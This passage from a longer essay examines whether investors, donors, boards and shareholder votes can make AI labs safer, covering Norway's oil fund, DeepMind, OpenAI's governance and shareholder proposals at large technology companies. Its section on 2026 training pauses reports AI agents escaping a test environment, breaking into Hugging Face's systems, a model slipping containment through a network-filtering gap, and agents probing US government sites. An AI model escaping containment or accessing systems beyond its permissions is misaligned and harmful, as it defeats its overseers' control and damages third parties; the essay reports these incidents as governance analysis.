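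The change mainly benefited makers of conventional arms, and most funds with ethical rules still refuse to own cluster munition producers. However, in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, arguing that it might need the weapons to stop a Russian attack. If other countries on Russia's border start buying them, companies will again have a financial reason to produce them. Textron stopped production when orders ran out, and it could restart without contradicting the reasons it gave for stopping.

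### Norway and the companies too large to exclude

In August 2025 Norway's fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar because its bulldozers were used in the Palestinian territories. The US government publicly objected. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, then said the Council on Ethics was about to look into Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google. A United Nations investigator had reported that the three companies gave Israel's government wide access to their cloud and AI systems.

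On 4 November, parliament suspended the council's power to recommend exclusions. Stoltenberg argued that selling shares in some of the world's largest companies would defeat the purpose of a broadly diversified fund. The fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's annual budget. At the end of June, the three companies made up $103 billion of the fund's $1.9 trillion, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. The feared sale of technology shares was worth up to $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

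It is unclear how likely that sale was. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the technology holdings had never been in danger. Norges Bank also had the final decision and could reject the council's advice. Parliament changed the rules anyway, before the council had recommended selling any of the three. Arild Hermstad, the leader of Norway's Greens, told The Irish Times that a big enough company could now do whatever it wanted.

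The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares. If investors with 2% of the money boycotted companies making up 15% of the market, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula would give an effect of less than one basis point, assuming a correlation of 0.7. But the boycotters would give up much more diversification than they do by avoiding a small industry. Norway could exclude makers of cluster munitions for two decades because their absence hardly affected the fund. Excluding the largest AI companies would be a noticeable sacrifice, and many owners would find it hard to defend because they have a legal duty to pensioners or taxpayers.

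A government committee delivered its review of the rules on 15 October 2026. According to Tveitdal (2026) in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, it proposed letting the fund own companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France. The council would keep investigating companies but would no longer recommend which ones to exclude, and financial concerns could sometimes outweigh ethical ones. Schjerva (2026) argues in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other large technology companies could in practice be largely safe from exclusion.

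The proposals may not become law. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the government needs to pass its budget, strongly object to owning nuclear weapons makers, and some members of Stoltenberg's Labour Party are also opposed, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The government will consult the public before it puts a proposal to parliament.

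Under the interim rules, the council sends Norges Bank its assessments of risky companies, and the bank can talk to a company, vote its shares or sell them within its normal investment limits. The fund therefore still has its votes, including on proposals about AI. But the council no longer publishes its assessments, so customers, recruits and other investors don't learn when it has found a problem. A published exclusion could embarrass a company even when the sale barely moved its share price.

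## DeepMind and OpenAI: money given for a say in safety

Norway's fund buys small stakes in companies that are already large. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, by contrast, invested in DeepMind, a London AI lab, while it was still a private start-up and its founders had more reason to listen to investors. A few years later, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. If money can buy a say in safety, it should have done so in cases like these.

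### DeepMind's investors and the ethics board

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his fortune at Skype. In 2009 he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and was persuaded. He then began investing in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

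This reasoning assumes that a lab will raise the money anyway. If so, Tallinn's investment doesn't speed the lab up, and an investor worried about safety gets shares that an indifferent one would have bought. But if few others are willing to invest, his money adds to the lab's funding instead of replacing someone else's. DeepMind was founded in 2010, when most investors thought human-level AI was a fantasy, so the assumption was shakier then than it would be now.

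Jaan Tallinn's fund skipped DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he explained in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He also sat on the board as an "investor director", according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*. The seat gave him information and a voice in meetings, but one director cannot decide anything alone.

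Musk invested about $5 million in DeepMind, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, and Fortune (2020) also lists him among the early investors. He told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Isaacson writes that Musk had tried to stop the sale by putting together a rival bid, but the founders chose Google. According to the Oxford Martin School, Tallinn said that Google's offer was not the best one financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety. He added that he had not known the details of the negotiations. Tallinn was a director and the sale would end his influence, so if he did not know the details, smaller investors can't have had much say in the deal.

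The sale turned the investors' shares into cash. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million, so Tallinn's 1% would have brought in roughly $4 million to $6.5 million, which he could spend on safety research. But he no longer had any say in how DeepMind behaved. Investing in start-ups for influence generally carries this problem, because successful start-ups are often sold, and the buyer then has all the votes.

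That left the ethics board, which Google had promised to the company rather than to its former shareholders. Google never publicly named its members. According to Isaacson, Musk hosted the board's first meeting at SpaceX in 2015 and came away thinking it was worthless. Musk had been DeepMind's most famous safety-motivated investor, and that December he responded to losing his influence by helping to found a competitor, OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google.

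DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating with Google for legal independence. They argued that no single company should control such powerful technology, and suggested a partial spin-out or a legal structure used by nonprofits. Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses, and its parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. After that, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

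Nobody outside Google could enforce this promise. Such a promise can still matter if whoever made it wants to keep it, and DeepMind did go on doing safety research inside Google. But the founders would have had more power if they had negotiated a binding right while Google still needed their signatures for the sale.

Tallinn himself thinks the strategy was doomed. He had also invested in Anthropic, but it and other labs declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Afterwards he told Semafor, "Plan A failed." He had also offered to fund safety research at OpenAI but never put money in.

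### What Open Philanthropy got for $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant was not an investment and brought no equity, and that the case for it "hinges on" the partnership rather than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

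OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations explicitly trying to build transformative AI. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on reducing risk. It also thought it could not plan usefully for events ten years away, and that being close to a leading lab would help it react to whatever happened. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and for more analysis of future policy problems.

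When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, but it expected more disagreements in future and thought these made the partnership more useful.

It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it easier for Karnofsky to learn what was happening inside OpenAI. They also meant that Open Philanthropy was relying partly on OpenAI's own staff for advice about which labs mattered.

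Critics objected at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if $30 million was not much money to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was a respected funder's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project.

In 2017, OpenAI probably needed the money more than outsiders could tell. Its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received. This weakens Hoffman's argument that OpenAI was mainly after the endorsement, but it strengthens the complaint that the grant helped pay for research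 that brought dangerous AI closer.

Boards meet in private, so it is hard to establish what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. People sympathetic to the grant say he made room for safety and governance at meetings and got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but they don't point to a particular decision he changed. They also recall that Altman treated the seat more as a friendly invitation than as something to sell. If so, Karnofsky might have got it with a smaller grant.

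OpenAI took its biggest steps towards becoming a business while Karnofsky was a director. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. He may have won the nonprofit better terms than it would otherwise have had, since its board kept legal control and the new structure capped investors' profits. Dario and Daniela Amodei then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year.

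In a later interview, Karnofsky defended the grant as a way to help with governance at a crucial early time. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not think this settled whether OpenAI had been harmful overall. Open Philanthropy had promised an in-depth review after three years to check whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It does not seem to have published one, so even its supporters have little evidence about whether the grant worked.

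### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant, but had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit arm, owed no duty to its investors, and could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Investors had accepted documents advising them to think of their money as something like a donation.

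On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The board said in a statement that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no details. Microsoft heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned that evening.

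On Saturday, investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees stood to become rich from the sale, which Altman's dismissal put in doubt.

On Sunday, Altman went back to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

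On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so the employees could have continued much of their work there. If the directors kept Altman out, they might be left in control of a lab with almost no staff.

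Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

No investor outvoted the directors or took them to court. Microsoft had power because it could hire the staff and run their models, and the staff had power because they were very hard to replace. This fits Broccardo and colleagues' view that workers leaving affects a company sooner than shareholders selling. It also supports their warning about owners with concentrated stakes, such as employees who have most of their wealth in a lab's stock.

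Employees may have had reasons other than greed for siding with Altman. Many admired him, and the board asked them to accept a drastic decision without explaining it. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had prepared a detailed public case.

It is also unclear how far the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, reviewing the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. On her account, safety was at least part of the dispute, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what it is told. Either way, the directors used their strongest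 power when they dismissed Altman, and he was reinstated within five days.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The next year OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Investors wanted a more ordinary company, and some made their funding conditional on it. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but it could halve the total if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This primary purchase gave SoftBank leverage, which worked against the nonprofit.

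OpenAI needed permission to restructure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They owned no shares, but they supervise charities, and under pressure from them OpenAI dropped its original plan. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in charge. The Foundation received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

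These percentages matter much less for control than they would at Exxon, because only the Foundation can appoint directors, through a special class of shares called Class N, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). An investor who bought $10 billion of OpenAI shares to make the company safer could not appoint a director. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry a vote for directors. The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders may have some part in removals.

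On safety, the agreement goes further than the usual duties of a public benefit corporation. Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on these matters, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

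In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI had already made the committee an independent part of the board, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as the committee's chair. The attorneys general made the committee harder to abolish. OpenAI must tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before it weakens the Foundation's Class N rights.

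Much of the pressure on the two officials came from outsiders without a financial stake. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise public letters from the group Not For Private Gain that urged the officials to block the restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Hedley considered the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power to halt releases two "silver linings" in a deal the group had opposed. Fortune (2025) quotes Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as saying his office had secured concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritise safety. None of OpenAI's donors had obtained anything comparable in writing.

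It is less clear whether the Foundation uses these powers. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence in his testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had caused delays in many other cases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why. The two delays would also mean much less if they lasted a few days rather than several months.

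The same report found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants but apparently nobody to help the committee, whose members work part-time. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Two new members of both boards ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation's stake, which pays for its grants, was worth close to $200 billion, so the body that can stop a release also gains a great deal when OpenAI grows.

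The agreement with California required a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He joins the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. He has more formal power over safety than Karnofsky had as one member of the full board, and his appointment did not involve a donation.

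OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Unless the terms change, public shareholders will have no more say over who runs the company than its private investors do today.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI more money in its early years than Open Philanthropy did. He left its board in 2018 after failing, by OpenAI's account, to get majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit company. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had accepted his gifts for a charity and then turned it into a business. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and the verdict in May went against him.

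Donors generally have little power to enforce the purpose of a gift. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, the state takes those beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Musk lost even though he could afford years of litigation and had emails in which the founders discussed what OpenAI was for. A donor with less money would probably never have reached a trial. Open Philanthropy would have been in no better position, because it gave its $30 million as general support.

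The verdict is weaker evidence about the mission. One of OpenAI's defences was that Musk had waited too long to sue, and a case can fail for that reason even if the charity behaved badly. Musk also owned a rival lab, xAI, which gave jurors a reason to doubt his motives. A donor who wants enforceable rights would do better to write them into the grant, for example by paying in yearly instalments that stop if the recipient changes its legal structure.

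In February 2025 Musk had also tried to buy control by leading a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which the board rejected. His early donations, his lawsuit and this bid all failed to give him control of OpenAI. The lawsuit did benefit the public in one way, because Kolter described under oath the committee's two requests for delay.

### Who stopped the training in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, as many safety-motivated investors would ask a lab to do. If an owner had prompted the pause, it would be the best evidence so far that a stake in a lab can make the lab safer.

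The first pause followed two events. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. The label applies to models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow Astra's development until adequate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

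OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Both sources attribute the pause to the company's policy and the July incident, and the announcement doesn't mention Microsoft, any other investor or the Foundation.

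The second pause came a month later. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI labs to slow down. OpenAI said that it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

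Employees had been adding to the pressure. Earlier in September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and the security incidents, but does not mention investors either.

An owner might have privately asked for a pause, just as the state pension funds studied by Kahn and colleagues seem to have made private requests to power companies. Microsoft in particular had a strong commercial interest in preventing another break-in. But the publicly known causes are enough to explain both pauses.

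The Foundation is the only owner with a clear right to intervene, but its role is uncertain. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the Foundation's safety committee oversees the decisions. The committee may well have approved the pauses or demanded them. It is also overseeing the company's investigation of the July break-in.

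The weeks before that break-in are less encouraging. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and restarted its cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about any of this. If nobody had, the committee could not have used its power to step in. The California agreement obliges OpenAI to report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, and the group has asked the company to say in the first report what the committee knew and when.

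## Shareholder votes on AI at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Anyone with a brokerage account can invest in frontier AI through the big technology companies. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta trains its own models, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Shareholders at all four have voted on AI proposals since 2023. The best-known proposals have all failed, and they dealt with misinformation, data and energy rather than the dangers that most worry safety-motivated investors.

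### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Since 1942, federal Rule 14a-8 has required listed American companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals in the material they send shareholders before a vote. A shareholder qualifies by holding at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The teacher with $10,000 of shares in a lab could file a proposal after three years. Her $500,000 in index funds doesn't count, because the funds own the underlying shares. She has 500 words to make her case, and the board prints its reply.

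A company may exclude a shareholder proposal from the vote on certain grounds, for example that it concerns ordinary business. It could raise that objection to a request to stop training a particular model, which is one reason to ask for a report instead. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta asked the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let them exclude 28 proposals in 2022 but only six in 2023, after losing most of the earlier challenges, according to *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* by Open MIC, which helps shareholders campaign on technology.

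In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped judging almost all these requests. If a company declared it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff relied on that declaration alone and replied that they did not object. In August 2026 they stopped replying at all, as the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) explains.

In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could leave out five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in 2026 and Meta none, so whether proposals reach a vote depends largely on how hard a company tries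 to exclude them.

For most of that period, the SEC's staff would still consider one objection, that a proposal was improper under state law. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested in October 2025 that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to make advisory proposals. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so they could have used this argument against nearly every proposal they received. But the staff received no requests based on state law that season.

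In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the rule. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. A shareholder could still pay to send out her own material. But management could vote other shareholders' proxies against her proposal unless those shareholders ticked a box to prevent it, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026).

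The SEC's main argument is that Congress never gave it the authority to make the rule. It also expects companies to save about $49,000 per proposal, a trivial amount for Alphabet, whose capital spending was $91 billion in 2025. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) wants Congress to oppose the change and objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price, but this is little help in judging AI proposals because they hardly ever pass. The SEC could hold its final vote before the 2027 annual meetings, though experts quoted in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could pause the change.

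If the rule is repealed, state law will matter much more, and Texas already allows strict limits on who may file proposals. Since September 2025, listed companies based there have been able to require that shareholders hold $1 million of the company's shares, or 3% of them, for six months, and canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI lab xAI and listed its shares in 2026, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so it can write these limits into its governing documents. Under them, the teacher would need a hundred times her $10,000 to file a proposal on her own. Anyone planning to buy SpaceX shares to file a proposal would need to check its bylaws first. Webb and Gambetta also report fears of a "race to bottom", in which states compete for companies by offering weaker shareholder rights.

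### What the proposals asked for

In the table, "outside votes" leaves out the founders and other insiders.

| Company and year | Request | Lead filer | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | Arjuna Capital | 21% |
| Meta, 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | Arjuna Capital | 56.3% of outside votes |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | Arjuna Capital | 45.7% of outside votes |
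| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on how well it checks whether customers, including armies, use its technology to abuse human rights | Group of 60 shareholders | Over 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% |
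| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Pension plan of the United Church of Canada | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | 1.5% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | Trillium (at Alphabet) | 18.4%, 7.3% and 6.9% |

Fortune (2024) reports that Arjuna, the investment firm that Exxon sued over a climate proposal, led the first three campaigns. Krist Novoselic, the bassist of Nirvana, presented the one at Microsoft. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), by contrast, is a conservative group. Its proposal got 12.2%, while two other conservative proposals at Alphabet's 2026 meeting, on political bias, got about 0.2% each. This suggests that voters cared more about the subject than about who filed the proposal.

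The companies gave similar replies, pointing to policies or disclosures they already had. Alphabet's board opposed all ten of that year's shareholder proposals. It cited the company's existing AI and data rules in response to the data proposal, and its AI Principles in response to the misinformation proposal (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, 2026). All three companies that received the climate proposal said they already made relevant disclosures (Insurance Journal, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, 2026).

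The table covers twelve votes. Four were on misinformation, four on energy or water, two on data, one on customers' abuse of human rights, and one on the board's oversight of AI. None was about how a company would stop its models from helping someone build a biological weapon or from escaping its control. Glass Lewis doesn't list severe or catastrophic risk among the topics of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A filing about misinformation at Alphabet, published by ICCR, uses "catastrophic" to describe the scale of false content and "existential" to describe a threat to the company.

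The proposal about Alphabet's audit committee came closest to addressing severe risks, because a committee responsible for AI could look into them too. But PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* shows that the risks the proposal's sponsors quoted from Alphabet's disclosures were mostly familiar legal ones, such as discrimination, privacy and copyright. A low vote for the proposal is therefore poor evidence of what shareholders think about losing control of AI.

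The spring 2026 shareholder meetings took place before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A proposal citing that incident might win more votes in 2027, if shareholders can still file one.

### Counting without the founders

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can defeat any proposal by themselves. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 53% of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% at Meta, because they own special shares with ten votes each. The overall result therefore hides what other shareholders think, but it is possible to estimate their support. If insiders cast a fraction s of the votes, all against, and the proposal gets a fraction p of the total, its support among everyone else is

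p/(1 − s)

If insiders with 51% of the votes oppose a proposal and it gets 15% overall, it has won about 31% of the remaining votes (15/49).

The calculation uses the insiders' fraction of the votes cast, which is usually larger than their fraction of all possible votes because many small shareholders don't vote. Alphabet's ten-vote shares, most of which belong to Page and Brin, carried 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion possible votes in 2026, or 58.9%. But shareholders cast only 12.37 billion votes on the AI proposals, so the ten-vote shares made up as much as 67.6% of the votes cast. The data proposal's 12.2% is therefore about 38% of outside votes (12.2/32.4). Using 58.9% would have given 30%.

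In *Meta AGM Results*, Mr. CorpGov calculates that support for the same proposal at Meta was 32.9% without Zuckerberg's votes, compared with 10.2% overall. Dividing 10.2% by the 39.2% of possible votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control gives 26%.

These figures are estimates because neither company publishes results by share class. At Alphabet, directors and executives hold 92% of the ten-vote shares and presumably vote with the board. If some owners of the other 8% voted for a proposal or did not vote, support among outside shareholders was lower than the estimate.

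The difference is largest on proposals to give every share one vote. These got 31% of all votes at Alphabet and 27% at Meta, but an estimated 96% and 85% of the votes cast by outside shareholders. The founders can keep refusing equal voting power for as long as they hold their special shares.

On these estimates, none of the 2026 AI proposals in the table at Alphabet or Meta won a majority of outside shareholders' votes, so they would have failed even with equal voting. AI proposals also lost by wide margins at Amazon and Microsoft, which have no special founders' shares. The one clear exception is Meta's 2024 misinformation proposal. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts its support at 56.3% of outside votes, so Zuckerberg's votes probably decided the result.

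Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis, even as the number of proposals reached double digits. Some of the drop may come from a change in topics, because a proposal for a report on water received little support at Alphabet. But support for misinformation proposals at Alphabet also fell, from 45.7% of outside shareholders' votes in 2024 to an estimated 28.6% in 2026. Different shareholders filed the two proposals, so the comparison is imperfect.

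Unequal voting rights can keep a proposal with substantial outside support off later ballots. Under the current rule, a company may exclude a repeated proposal if its support in the most recent vote was below a threshold, which is 5% if shareholders voted on it once in the past five years, 15% if they voted twice, and 25% if they voted three times. NLPC's data proposal has gone to a vote twice at both Alphabet and Meta and got less than 15% each time. The rule counts the founders' votes, so both companies could exclude the proposal in 2027 even though more than 30% of outside votes supported it.

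### How large investors voted

Norway's fund, New York City's comptroller and CalSTRS (the teachers' pension fund that had backed Engine No. 1 at Exxon) supported the 2023 proposal at Microsoft, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. Although these are large, respected owners, 79% of the votes were against the proposal or were abstentions.

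BlackRock is the largest outside holder disclosed at Alphabet, with about 2.5% of the votes, or roughly 355 million. The water proposal got 185 million votes in favor, so BlackRock cannot have cast all its votes for it. The audit committee proposal got 461 million. If BlackRock had voted for it, all other shareholders together would have cast only about 100 million votes in favor, so BlackRock probably opposed it. The data proposal got 1.5 billion, so BlackRock could have voted either way.

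Glass Lewis attributes the low support for board changes to shareholders' reluctance to override directors unless a filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Shareholders may also have thought the audit committee was too busy to take on AI. As with the gun makers, a safety-motivated investor will probably get more votes by asking for a report than for a change to the product.

### What the companies did afterwards

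A 2024 shareholder proposal asking Alphabet for a report on misinformation won nearly half of outside votes, and shareholders were still asking for a similar report in 2026. At Amazon, a proposal on AI and climate goals got 20.1% of the vote in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026. The company opposed it both times.

Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and it met once that year. The board cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal about AI oversight, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case where a proposal may have influenced the company. The evidence is weak because Alphabet created the committee eight months before the vote, and a company of its size has many other reasons to want one.

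The human rights proposal at Microsoft, which shareholders will vote on again on 8 December 2026, is the best supported of those still pending. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of Catholic sisters, filed it this time with 55 other shareholders. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for last year's group, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The campaigners made their case to other shareholders in a notice on the SEC's public filing system. A second SEC proposal would stop investors from filing such notices there, according to WilmerHale, so a similar campaign next year might have to reach voters another way.

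Microsoft made the clearest concession in private talks. NLPC asked it to keep letting shareholders file proposals whatever happens to the federal rule, and Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). NLPC has made the same request of Oracle and Procter & Gamble. Microsoft's promise doesn't change how it develops or sells AI, but it gives shareholders at least one more year to propose changes.

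## Anthropic's early investors who cared about safety

Anthropic's first investors were better placed to influence the company than someone buying Microsoft shares today, who joins millions of other owners of a company that settled its aims long ago. Anthropic was a few months old, its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and several of the investors shared their worries. These investors probably helped Anthropic start on its founders' terms, but there is very little evidence that they later changed what it did.

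### The first two rounds

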